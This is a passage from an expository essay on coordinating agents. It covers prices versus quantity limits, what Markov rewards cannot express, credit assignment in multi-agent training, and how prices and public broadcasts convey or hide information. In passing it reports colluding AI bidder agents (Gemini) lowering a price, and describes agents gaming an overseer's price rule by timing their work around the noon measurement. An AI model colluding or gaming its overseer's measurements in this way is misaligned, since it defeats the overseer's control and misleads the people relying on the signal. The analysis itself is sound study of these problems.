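The initial choice matters less if the overseer can revise its signal, as in the repeated price adjustments described earlier. Weitzman notes that the choice would not matter if the overseer could adjust constantly and agents responded at once. Karp and Traeger report that more frequent revision favours a tax. But this changes if agents can save permits for later, because the permit price then depends on what they expect the overseer to do next. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) estimates that for climate change, permits tradable over time are worth $2 billion more over five years than a tax. The tax can still be better if politics rather than evidence drives the revisions.

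If agents can save permits, the permit price can also reflect what they know about the harm. *The Informational Role of Emission Markets* (Lemoine, 2026) models traders who each have a rough private estimate of the harm per tonne and know that the overseer will later learn the true figure and adjust the limit. Those who expect serious harm buy permits early, which raises the price and reduces emissions at once. A fixed tax would reflect only the overseer's own estimate. Lemoine finds that a limit can work better than a tax even if every tonne does the same harm, a case where Weitzman's formula always favours the tax. But errors in the traders' estimates and purchases unrelated to harm also move the permit price, so a tax can still be better if marginal cost is steep.

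In all these comparisons, a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, studies an overseer that knows the average effect of an activity on others but not which agents cause most of it. Asking the agents doesn't help, because they gain nothing by reporting their effects truthfully. The overseer can use any price schedule and wants the one with the best worst-case result.

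Kang's main example is vaccination. A subsidy persuades the people who are most willing to be vaccinated, but they may already be careful not to infect others. In the worst case, nearly all the benefit to others would come from vaccinating the people who still refuse, so the subsidy achieves almost none of it. The best policy is therefore either to require vaccination or not to intervene. More generally, the overseer should set a minimum for helpful activities and a maximum for harmful ones. But if it knows that the most willing people also bring the greatest benefit to others, a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit is best.

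Planning for the worst case does not always favour limits, though. *Robust Procurement* (2025) finds that a regulator unsure about the demand for a seller's product can guarantee the same worst-case result by regulating either the price or the quantity.

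## What can a single reward number not convey?

Prices and limits steer agents that already have goals. An overseer that trains its agents can also shape those goals through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise the expected total reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can be stated as maximising such a total, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. If it held without conditions, an overseer could convey any goal with one number per step.

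In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate the task an overseer has in mind from the reward meant to convey it. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every state. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible total and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier ones.

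### A task that no reward fits

Suppose an agent passes through room A and then room B, turning left or right in each. The overseer accepts two left turns or two right turns, but not one of each. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for turning left and right in room A, and b_L and b_R the corresponding rewards in room B.

| | Left in B | Right in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Left in A** | a_L + b_L (acceptable) | a_L + b_R (forbidden) |
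| **Right in A** | a_R + b_L (forbidden) | a_R + b_R (acceptable) |

The two acceptable totals add up to a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, and so do the two forbidden ones. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total V, the forbidden ones together earn 2V. Neither can earn more than V, so both earn exactly V. If "left in both" and "right in both" are optimal, then each turn is optimal in each room, and so the mixtures are optimal too.

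Letting the acceptable policies earn different amounts doesn't help. Because the sums are equal, the better of the forbidden policies always earns at least as much as the worse of the acceptable ones. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

The overseer could easily reward only "left in both". Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward. The difficulty comes from leaving the choice open while making the two decisions depend on each other.

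A reward can only approximate some tasks. Suppose the overseer wants the agent to run a safety check in at least one of two rooms. A reward of 1 per check gives a total of 2 for checking both rooms, 1 for checking either room alone, and 0 for checking neither, so the only unacceptable policy ranks last. But an agent that maximises this reward will always check both rooms, and no other reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse.

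Abel and colleagues tested how common such problems are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without one rose as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or determine that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. A task may even have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

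### Two agents, one convention

The proof also applies with two agents in place of the two rooms. Suppose two programs exchange measurements, and the overseer doesn't mind whether they use metric or imperial units as long as both use the same. Each program receives a reward that depends only on its own choice. These rewards can make both conventions optimal only if each program receives the same reward for metric as for imperial. A mismatch then gives them the same reward as a match.

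A joint reward solves this part of the problem. If both programs earn 1 when their units match and 0 when they don't, only the two conventions are optimal. But both conventions earn the same reward, so it doesn't indicate which one to choose. If programs choose at random and at the same time, two will match half the time, but ten will all match only once in 512 attempts on average. Programs can learn a convention over many rounds, but one that joins later won't know it.

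The overseer could instead broadcast one bit that identifies the convention, and reward each program for following it. Each program's reward still depends only on what that program has observed and done, but the bit links the programs' choices. One bit is enough for any number of programs. The overseer doesn't have to know which convention is better, because a program that knows could send the bit.

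A single agent can use its memory in the same way. If the state in room B includes the agent's turn in room A, the overseer can reward it for repeating that turn. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, which track past events and adjust rewards accordingly, can express a ranking of this kind that Markov rewards cannot.

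### Which goals fit a reward?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exact conditions. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries over histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if

- the ranking covers any two lotteries, even if it only calls them equally good,
- it contains no cycles,
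- mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third never changes which of them ranks higher,
- for any lottery that ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good,
- and putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever the histories are.

All but the last are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which give each history h a value u(h). Writing t·A for history A preceded by step t, the last condition is

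u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

If B is the empty history, with a value of 0, this becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). The value of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest, which is how reinforcement learning adds up rewards.

The two-room task breaks the last condition. After a left turn in room A, turning left in room B must be worth more than turning right, and after a right turn in room A, it must be worth less. Since γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can shrink or erase a difference in value but cannot reverse it.

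A goal that meets only the other four conditions can still be expressed with a more complicated kind of reward. Each step's reward is how much that step changes the value of the whole history so far. One number per step is enough for such goals, as long as whoever calculates it remembers everything that matters.

Goals with limits can break the rule about mixing. Suppose an overseer wants as much output as possible with at most 1 error on average. Plan A produces 5 units with 1 error and plan B produces 10 units with 2 errors, so only plan A is allowed. Now let a coin toss decide whether the agent carries out its plan or does nothing. Plan A then averages 2.5 units with 0.5 errors and plan B averages 5 units with 1 error, so both are allowed and plan B is better. No reward can produce this reversal, because the coin toss halves both plans' expected rewards and adds the same amount to each,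 which leaves their order unchanged.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single Markov reward can express a combination of an overseer's objectives only if the combination is a weighted sum. They count a combination as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies correctly, because training often does not find the best one.

A single reward number cannot convey the goal of making the weaker of two projects as strong as possible. Suppose three plans give the projects scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The overseer wants the balanced plan. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with positive weights that add up to 1, the balanced plan always gets a reward of 4. One of the weights is at least 1/2, so one of the lopsided plans gets at least 5. Skalse and Abate also rule out strict priorities, where one objective always comes before another, and goals that count how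 many objectives reach a threshold, except in trivial cases.

Caution is also hard to express in a single reward number. An overseer might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists would model this preference by maximising the average of a function that flattens out, such as the square root of the total. But a Markov reward arrives step by step, and the square roots of the parts don't add up to the square root of the whole. Taking the root at each step would make two rewards of 4 count as √4 + √4 = 4, the same as a single reward of 16. Skalse and Abate prove that no other conversion works if each step counts at least half as much as the one before. Any reward that ranks all conceivable sequences of steps in the same order has the same totals, apart from a change of scale and a constant. An overseer that knows the environment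 in detail can sometimes design a reward that works there, but it may fail in other environments.

Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses the instruction "always be able to return to the start" in every environment, because the instruction concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. In a known environment, the overseer can list every state from which there is no way back and penalise the agent for entering one. An overseer that relies on the agent to explore can't write that reward in advance. Skalse and Abate also point to learning algorithms that pursue strict priorities, limits or caution directly. These algorithms need more than one reward number, for example a separate score for each objective and a rule for combining them.

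### Whose work earned the reward?

A team may learn very little even from a reward that expresses the goal perfectly, because a single number doesn't show how much each agent contributed to the result. Rewarding each agent for its own success avoids this problem but can discourage agents from helping one another.

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four small language models on a task in which each agent received a private number. A team succeeded if any of its agents submitted all four numbers in ascending order. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams whose agents were each rewarded only for their own correct list. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, so agents with individual rewards waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending them.

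In another task, agents searched for an exit that any of them could find alone. The two kinds of reward worked about equally well in that task, because teammates' reports helped each agent reach the exit. Jha and colleagues trained only once per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 93% and 13% is large, and the agents' silence explains it.

The agents also learned how to communicate from the shared reward. The prompt explained the task and showed an example message, but assigned no roles. By the end of training, every agent broadcast its number exactly once in about 80% of teams. The skill carried over to teams of up to twelve, but success fell as teams grew, and teams of sixteen mostly failed.

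Training with a shared reward becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose the reward is the sum of N agents' contributions, which vary independently, each with a variance of 1. To any one agent, the other contributions are noise with a variance of N − 1. With 1,500 agents, the noise has a standard deviation of about 39. If an action adds 1 to the total, the agent has to average about 1,500 attempts just to reduce the noise to the size of that effect.

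In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) used a simple game where agents share resources of limited capacity to measure the variance of the estimate that each agent uses to improve its policy. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

An overseer can remove much of the noise by rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution,

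Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ,

where G is the value of the team's result and G₋ᵢ is the value calculated without agent i's action. Since agent i can't influence G₋ᵢ, any change in its action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. An agent that increases its own reward therefore also increases the team's value. (The payments that keep selfish agents honest work in the same way.) If the team's value is just a sum of separate contributions, Dᵢ is the agent's own contribution and the noise disappears completely.

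In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer compared three rewards in a simulation where 168 agents each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6), which is highest with 6 visitors. In one version all seven nights count, and in the other only one does.

| Each agent's reward | Weeks to reach the best result, one night counts | Weeks to reach the best result, seven nights count | Team value in a typical seven-night run, week 2,000 |
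|---|---|---|---|
| **Marginal contribution** | About 250 | Under 220 | 13.05 |
| **Whole team's value** | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| **Equal share of its night's value** | Never | Never | 3.25 |

When all seven nights count, the best plan is to send 6 agents to each of six nights and the remaining 132 to the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing. If an agent moved from the crowded night to one with 6 visitors, its share would rise from almost zero to 0.31, but the value of the night it joined would fall from 2.21 to 2.18. If agents are rewarded with equal shares of their night's value, they keep moving until all the nights are overcrowded. If they are rewarded with their marginal contribution, an agent would receive −0.03 for moving, so it stays.

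If the agents know how a night's value depends on attendance, the overseer can broadcast seven attendance figures instead of sending 168 separate marginal rewards. Each agent can then calculate its own reward from the attendance on the night it chose.

Wolpert and colleagues found that marginal rewards kept working as they added agents, while the shared reward worked less and less well. But Yang and Liu argue that noise still grows with the number of agents in methods that extract each agent's contribution from a shared reward. The two situations differ because the computer calculates marginal contributions exactly from a known formula in the bar simulation, whereas many later methods have to estimate them. Even an exact calculation can leave some noise, because an agent's contribution may depend on what the others do. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that,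 in general, rewards cannot both match the team's goal and depend only on each agent's own actions.

Yang and Liu give agents more information than a reward. They use an existing model of the system, such as queueing theory for a data centre, to calculate a target load for each server. Each agent then learns from both the shared reward and the gap between the actual and target loads on the servers it affects. An agent can use these gaps to decide which way to shift its work, much as it would use a separate price for each server. The variance of this additional signal levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards. Teams of up to 1,500 agents learned to schedule computing jobs in fewer than 10 rounds of training on average. The method needs a model whose targets move agents in the right direction, which an overseer won't have for most open-ended work.

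For teams of language models, the overseer could instead rerun part of the work to see what difference a message made. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that resetting a physical environment to an earlier decision is difficult or impossible. A team that works through shared text, however, leaves a record from which it can continue with a different message. Such reruns can require a lot of computation when the texts are long, so *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses less demanding approximations to discourage agents from relying on their teammates' work.

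### Work that nobody measures

Rewards can make agents care about things that budget sets could not verify, but only if the overseer can measure those things. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom study what happens when the overseer can measure only some of an agent's tasks. If the tasks compete for the same time or attention, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

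Suppose a programmer is happy to work 10 hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are split between writing code and checking it. The overseer can measure only the writing. If the value of the result is the hours spent writing multiplied by the hours spent checking, the best split is 5 and 5, for a value of 25. On a fixed salary, the programmer will accept this split. But even a tiny bonus for writing gives the programmer a reason to spend all 10 hours writing, which reduces the value to zero.

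Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even if the task the bonus rewards is easy to measure accurately. They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort from the others. The problem is less serious if good work on one task makes the other easier.

The advice to pay a fixed wage depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus. It does not carry over directly to an AI agent that learns only from its rewards, because a constant reward gives the agent no reason to change its behaviour. An overseer can still split the tasks between agents, but the agent doing the unmeasured task needs some other source of guidance.

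### How much faster do agents learn from words?

Feedback in words can identify what went wrong, which can make learning much faster. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must find a hidden L-step solution, choosing each step from |S| options. The table shows how the difficulty of learning grows under different kinds of feedback, leaving out constant factors. The last column gives the bits needed for each message in the example.

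| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty | With 10 options and 5 steps | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether the whole answer is right** | \|S\|ᴸ | 100,000 | 1 |
| **Position of the first error** | \|S\| × L | 50 | 3 |
| **Correction of the first error** | L | 5 | 6 |
| **The full solution** | Constant | 1 | 17 |

If the agent is told only "right" or "wrong", each failure rules out one of 100,000 possible answers, and it needs about 50,000 attempts on average. If it learns where the first error is, it can try up to 10 options for the first step, keep the one that works, and move to the next. With corrections, each attempt settles at least one more step.

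The longer messages also need far fewer bits in total. Sending only "right" or "wrong" can take up to 100,000 bits over all attempts, compared with about 150 bits for error positions, 30 for corrections and 17 for the full solution.

A reward equal to the number of correct steps before the first error would convey the error's position as well as words do. The 100,000 attempts result from an all-or-nothing reward, and partial credit can avoid most of them. A number is less practical for conveying corrections, because the agent would need a code book to translate it into a step.

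More detailed feedback also requires more from the overseer. It may be able to recognise a wrong answer by running a test, but it has to check individual steps to find the first error, and know the right step to correct it. An overseer that lacks its agents' private information may be unable to give any feedback beyond the first row of the table.

Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by how many attempts can still reveal something new about the reward after the agent has heard the feedback on earlier ones. Their results rest on three assumptions about the agent's hypotheses, which are possible descriptions of the task:

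- The true description is among them, and the agent can work out which actions each one would reward.
- The agent can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback it has received.
- On average, the feedback fits the true hypothesis at least as well as any other.

By this measure, learning from the feedback is never harder than learning from the reward itself if the feedback also distinguishes between any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. Random text does not distinguish between them, and the agent learns nothing from it. The measure can exaggerate the difficulty. When the feedback identifies the best action but reveals nothing about the other actions' rewards, the measure is infinite, although the agent needs only one attempt.

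Xu and colleagues tested a learning procedure based on this theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the games Battleship and Minesweeper. The model proposed several hypotheses that fit the feedback, proposed an action for each, and scored every action under every hypothesis. If one action was best under all of them, the model took it. Otherwise, it tried the action with the highest score. This earned more reward than asking the model to reason to a single action, especially in Minesweeper, where gathering information is essential. The experiments compare ways of using feedback, so they don't test the differences between the rows of the table.

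Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that a correct but repetitive answer and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8, although they need different improvements. They train a model on answers paired with written critiques, so that it learns what kind of answer leads to a given critique. Users then ask for an answer that would receive praise. The resulting models matched or outperformed models trained with strong reward-based methods, even though nobody had converted the critiques into scores or sorted them into good and bad.

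## What do agents lose by seeing totals and not their causes?

Aggregate signals, such as prices and total demand, combine many causes without showing which one changed the number. A score of 0.8, for example, can result from either of two quite different faults in an answer. Hayek considered this an advantage. In his example, users of tin don't need to know whether its price rose because someone found a new use for it or because a source of supply disappeared. He compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. Only the few people who notice the new use or the gap in supply, and redirect tin towards it, need to know the cause.

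Hayek's claim is right if

- the cause affects an agent's best action only through the price,
- the price is correct,
- and the price changes when circumstances do.

An agent deciding whether to invest may need to know more than today's price. Suppose a rise in the price of tin costs a cannery an extra 10 a month, and a machine that costs 60 would avoid this. If a strike has closed a mine for 2 months, the machine saves 20, so buying it loses the cannery 40. If the mine has run out and the shortage lasts 12 months, the machine saves 120, so buying it gains the cannery 60. Today's price is the same in both cases. If they are equally likely, a cannery that sees only the price should buy the machine, for an average gain of 10. If it knew the cause, it would buy only when the mine has run out, and its average gain would be 30.

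One bit, "temporary" or "lasting", is therefore worth 20 to the cannery. A second price, for tin delivered in six months, could provide much the same information, because it would stay high only if the mine had run out.

A price can also mislead an agent. Suppose tin becomes cheaper because other canneries have discovered that it contaminates food. A cannery that sees only the lower price will buy more. Segal discusses such cases as "interdependent values," where one agent's preferences depend on what other agents know. Economists usually model them with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which agents use prices both to calculate what they can afford and to infer what others know, so a cannery would consider why tin had become cheaper.

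Incorrect prices mislead agents even when the cause doesn't otherwise concern them. Colluding bidders, like the Gemini agents described earlier, can lower a price without making anything more plentiful. Prices also work less well as they become more rigid, Hayek admits, although other terms of a contract may still adjust. If a supplier fixes its price for a year and a mine closes, users may notice nothing until deliveries arrive late, whereas news of the closure would reach them sooner.

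### Two causes behind one number

Lucas (1972), in *Expectations and the Neutrality of Money*, studies producers in two markets that can't communicate. Each period, chance determines how many producers are in each market and how much new money the government issues. A producer sees only the price in its own market. A high price is a good reason to produce more if it results from having few producers in the market, but not if it results from more money everywhere, because the producer's earnings will then buy less later. In this model, 20% more money has the same effect on the price as one-sixth fewer producers.

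If only the amount of money or only the number of producers varied, producers could work out the change from the price and respond correctly, which in the case of money means keeping their output the same. When both vary, they have to hedge, so new money leads them to change their output even though they make the best use of what they see.

A simple case shows how much an agent loses by hedging. Suppose a signal s is the sum of a local shock l, with variance 1, and a common shock c, with variance 3. The shocks are independent and normally distributed around zero. The agent's ideal action is equal to l, but it sees only s. Lecture notes from Reed College give the best estimate, which attributes to the local shock its share of the total variance:

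estimate of l = s × 1/(1 + 3) = s/4.

| Cause of a signal of 4 | Ideal action | Action taken | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local shock of 4** | 4 | 1 | 3 too low |
| **Common shock of 4** | 0 | 1 | 1 too high |
| **Local shock of 1, common shock of 3** | 1 | 1 | None |

An agent that uses only the total has an average squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for an agent that ignores the total and 0 for one that knows the local shock. Using the total therefore removes only a quarter of the error.

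When there are many agents, their errors about local shocks mostly cancel out, but their errors about the common shock add up because every agent makes the same one. If a common shock of 4 reaches 1,000 agents, together they do about 1,000 units too much.

Short messages can correct most of this. An agent that learns one other agent's signal reduces its average squared error from 0.75 to 0.43, and one that learns nine others reduces it to 0.10, because it can better estimate the part the signals share. An overseer that sees all 1,000 signals can do better still by broadcasting their average, which is very close to the common shock. Each agent subtracts this average from its own signal to find its local shock almost exactly, so the overseer can send everyone the same number instead of 1,000 separate explanations.

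The overseer's behaviour also affects how agents interpret a signal. If it often changes a price for reasons that concern all agents equally, the variance of the common shock might rise from 3 to 9. Agents would then attribute only a tenth of any price change to local causes, and would respond less when local conditions did change.

Lucas's model has an obvious weakness as an explanation of business cycles, because producers could look up the common shock in the figures that governments publish on money and prices. *Dispersed information and the non-neutrality of money* (Clerc and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2022) nevertheless reports that economists have shown renewed interest in the idea.

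### A price that reveals nothing

In Lucas's model, the price reveals something about each cause. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which it reveals nothing. Two agents each see the result of one fair coin toss. They trade a security that pays $1 if the coins differ and nothing if they match. Whatever an agent sees, it thinks the security has an even chance of paying, so it bids $0.50. The price is the average of the bids, so it is also $0.50. Neither agent learns anything from it, and every later round is the same. Yet the two results together determine what the security is worth, and either agent could let the other work it out by sending one bit.

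In Segal's business version, a car company's marketing manager knows which of two car bodies will be popular, and its manufacturing manager knows which will be cheap to make. Profits depend on whether the popular body is also the cheap one. Segal uses the example to question proposals to replace managers who gather information and make decisions with prediction markets, in which people bet on future events.

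The market does work if the security pays when at least one coin shows heads. An agent that sees tails bids $0.50 and one that sees heads bids $1. If the price is $0.75, the agent that saw tails can infer that the other saw heads, and both bid $1 in the next round.

Feigenbaum and colleagues study securities that pay either $1 or nothing, in a market where each of n agents has one bit of information. They prove that the price always becomes correct if the security gives each bit a fixed weight and pays when the weighted sum reaches a threshold, as in a majority vote. This takes at most n rounds, and some of these securities need at least n/2. For any other security, some initial beliefs keep the price at $0.50. The coin example has no suitable weights, because heads on one coin guarantees payment if the other shows tails and rules it out if the other shows heads.

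However, these failures depend on the probabilities balancing exactly. If the first coin shows heads with probability 0.6, the agent that sees the second coin bids $0.60 if it sees tails and $0.40 if it sees heads. The price is then $0.55 or $0.45, which reveals the second coin to the other agent. Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that their negative results rely on very specific beliefs. They also assume that agents bid honestly and know the price with unlimited precision. If the first coin showed heads with probability 0.5001, the two possible prices would differ by only a hundredth of a cent, and a little noise would hide the difference.

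When agents each know more than a single bit, there may be too few prices to reveal everything they know. Ten goods have nine relative prices, but 1,000 agents that each know one real number together know 1,000 numbers. Segal argues that prices generally can't reveal everything relevant in such cases. Allen (1981), in *Generic Existence of Completely Revealing Equilibria for Economies with Uncertainty*, finds that most economies do have equilibrium prices that reveal all the information if it has few enough dimensions compared with the prices and agents' characteristics don't vary too much with it.

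*The generic existence of rational expectations equilibrium in the higher dimensional case* (Jordan, 1982) complicates Segal's argument by showing that typical economies have equilibria whose prices come arbitrarily close to revealing everything, even when the information has more dimensions than the prices. But agents would have to read those prices very precisely. Recovering 1,000 numbers of 10 bits each from nine prices would take more than 1,100 bits per price, much as with the interleaved digits discussed earlier. When the information and the prices have the same number of dimensions, some economies have no equilibrium, because what agents learn from a price changes what they demand, which changes the price.

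Agents may not need all the information, only what is relevant to their decisions. Jordan (1983), in *On the Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, asks when asset prices reveal this much and continue to do so after slight changes in what investors own or in how their information relates to future values. This is possible only if

- all investors care only about their average gain,
- all have the same constant degree of caution relative to their wealth, measured from a baseline that may differ between them,
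- or, for every investor, the amount it is willing to risk doesn't depend on its wealth.

A mixture of cautious and bold investors can satisfy the last condition, but only if none of them becomes bolder as it grows richer.

### Who would pay to find out?

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, by Grossman and Stiglitz, describes a different problem that would arise if a price revealed everything. An asset's return has one part that traders can learn by paying a cost c and another that nobody can predict. Informed traders buy when the knowable part is high, which raises the price, so others can learn from the price for free. If the price revealed the knowable part completely, nobody would pay c. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and paying would be worthwhile again. So there is no equilibrium unless something keeps the price from revealing everything.

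In their model, random changes in supply do this. An uninformed trader can't tell whether a price is high because of good news or because of low supply. In equilibrium, as long as some but not all traders pay for information, the share ρ² of the variation in price that reflects the knowable part satisfies

1 − ρ² = (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n.

Here a is traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by that of the unpredictable part. If a and n are both 1 and the cost is 0.1, the share is 78%. Halving the cost raises it to 89%. The formula doesn't include the amount of noise in supply. More noise makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it, and their trades make the price exactly as informative as before.

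The argument depends on traders being self-interested. Agents with a common goal would investigate whenever the result was worth the effort to the team, even if everyone else learned it without investigating. An overseer with selfish agents has to reward them for investigating or let them keep some of the advantage they gain from it.

### Overreacting to a public signal

Agents may also rely too heavily on a number that they all see. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models agents that each want their action to be close to an unknown state θ and to the other agents' actions. A number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much each agent cares about matching the others. All agents see a broadcast estimate of θ with precision α, and each also has a private estimate with precision β. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error.) One agent's gain from matching is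 another's loss, so only closeness to θ matters for the group as a whole.

An agent that cared only about θ would give the broadcast a weight of α/(α + β). With the matching motive, the weight rises to

α/(α + (1 − r)β).

Agents give the broadcast extra weight because every other agent has seen it too, so it is a better guide to what the others will do than any private estimate. The table shows the effect for r = 3/4 and β = 1.

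| Precision of the broadcast | Its weight without matching | Its weight with matching | Squared error without matching | Squared error with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **1/8** | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| **1/2** | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| **2** | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

A poor broadcast can therefore be worse than none, even though every agent behaves rationally. Morris and Shin note that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures made financial markets too volatile.

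In a comment with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) argues that the model actually favours openness. Making the broadcast slightly more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than 1/8. The public estimate would have to be at least eight times noisier than a single agent's private one, which is unlikely for a central bank that spends far more on research than any private forecaster. Broadcasting is also better than silence whenever α is greater than (2r − 1)β, which is always true when the two estimates are equally precise.

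Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*. They add that when agents care mostly about matching each other, a broadcast can still need to be quite precise to be better than silence. At r = 0.95, for example, it must be at least 90% as precise as the private estimates.

They also consider private estimates that share an error, such as a mistaken conventional wisdom. In their example, r is 1/2 and a central bank has two equally precise estimates, one of which shares the agents' mistake. If the bank broadcasts its best estimate based on both, the agents' average squared error is 0.39. If it broadcasts only the independent one, the error falls to 0.35, although the broadcast is less precise. Svensson considers it more realistic that the estimate with the shared mistake is the more precise one. If that estimate contains half as much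 of the mistake, broadcasting the best estimate reduces the error to 0.20.

The danger is greater when the overseer cares about the agents' total output, because private errors mostly cancel out while an error in the broadcast affects everyone in the same direction. With 100 agents and α = β = 1, the overseer would want them to weight the broadcast at about 0.01. If they weight it at 0.80, as in the table, the squared error of their average action is 0.64 instead of 0.01. Morris and Shin caution that this calculation holds only if private errors are independent, which they won't be for real agents with similar sources.

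The case against disclosure is considerably stronger when the central bank can act on the economy directly as well as make announcements, as in James and Lawler (2007), *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find that in a broader class of economies, a motive to match others makes total activity more volatile. Morris and Shin show that agents who want to avoid one another's choices, as when they look for an idle server, rely too much on their private information instead.

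An overseer that designs its agents' rewards can choose r. It can avoid overreaction by not rewarding agents for matching one another. But if matching is part of the goal, as with the two programs that had to use the same units, agents should give the broadcast more weight.

### Why might an overseer withhold reasons?

Segal notes that the more information a procedure reveals, the more ways agents or the overseer have to exploit it. Suppose the price of processor time rises because one firm has to finish a job by Friday. The higher price is enough to make other firms free up time. If the overseer also announced the reason, those other firms would know that the first firm couldn't wait, and they could hold out for more money.

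Totals protect privacy only partly. If two agents share a resource and one knows the total, it can subtract its own use to find the other's. In a large group, comparing two totals can reveal one agent's request. If requests rise from 50,000 to 50,012 hours when a new agent joins and nobody else changes its request, the new agent requested 12 hours. A price that combines private information well may also expose it. In the market for the security that paid if either coin showed heads, a price of $0.75 revealed the other agent's coin. The price of $0.50 in the original example revealed neither coin, but it was useless as a forecast.

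Knowing the reason for a rule can also help agents game it. The expert in the earlier example was honest only while the manager's goal stayed hidden. If an overseer explains that it sets the price of processor time from the load at noon, agents can move their work to five past twelve and keep the price low without using less processor time. Secrecy may not prevent this for long. Grossman and Stiglitz's uninformed traders learn how prices relate to returns by watching many past cases, and agents could discover that noon matters in the same way.

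An overseer can often give part of a reason without these risks. The word "temporary" would have helped the cannery without identifying the mine, and an average over 1,000 signals reveals very little about any one agent. Part of a reason isn't enough when the missing details affect what an agent should do. For example, a cannery that uses contaminated tin has to know about the contamination.

### Can agents detect a wrong signal?

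An agent can compare a broadcast with its own information, but one comparison exposes only large errors. In Morris and Shin's model with α = β = 1, the gap between an honest broadcast and a private estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a single agent won't notice if someone secretly adds 1 to the broadcast. If someone adds 1 every round and the errors are independent from round to round, the agent's average gap over 100 rounds will be about 1, seven times its standard deviation of 0.14.

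Agents that pool their private estimates can detect an error in the broadcast sooner. The average of 100 independent estimates is typically within 0.1 of the truth, so the agents can measure the broadcast's error in a single round. They still can't tell whether someone manipulated the broadcast, because an honest one is often wrong by 1 too.

Traders can also check prices against outcomes. Those who have learned how prices usually relate to returns may notice when the relation changes, but only after enough returns have come in, and by then they have already acted on the wrong prices.

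The overseer may find it just as hard to notice its own mistake. Morris and colleagues warn that a central bank looking to markets for guidance will see "merely its own reflection" if it has shaped their beliefs too well. With the weights in the table for α = 1, agents' average action is 0.8 times the broadcast plus 0.2 times the true state. If the broadcast is too high by 5, the average action is too high by 4, so the overseer sees a gap of only 1 between them. It could calculate the true state from the average action if it knew the weights, but any error in measuring that action would be five times as large in the result.

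Agents can check some prices without knowing the reasons behind them if they also see the total and the capacity. In the earlier example with three agents, doubling the correct price would lead the agents to ask for only 5 of the 10 units of processor time. Broadcasting this total would show every agent that half the capacity is idle and the price is too high.

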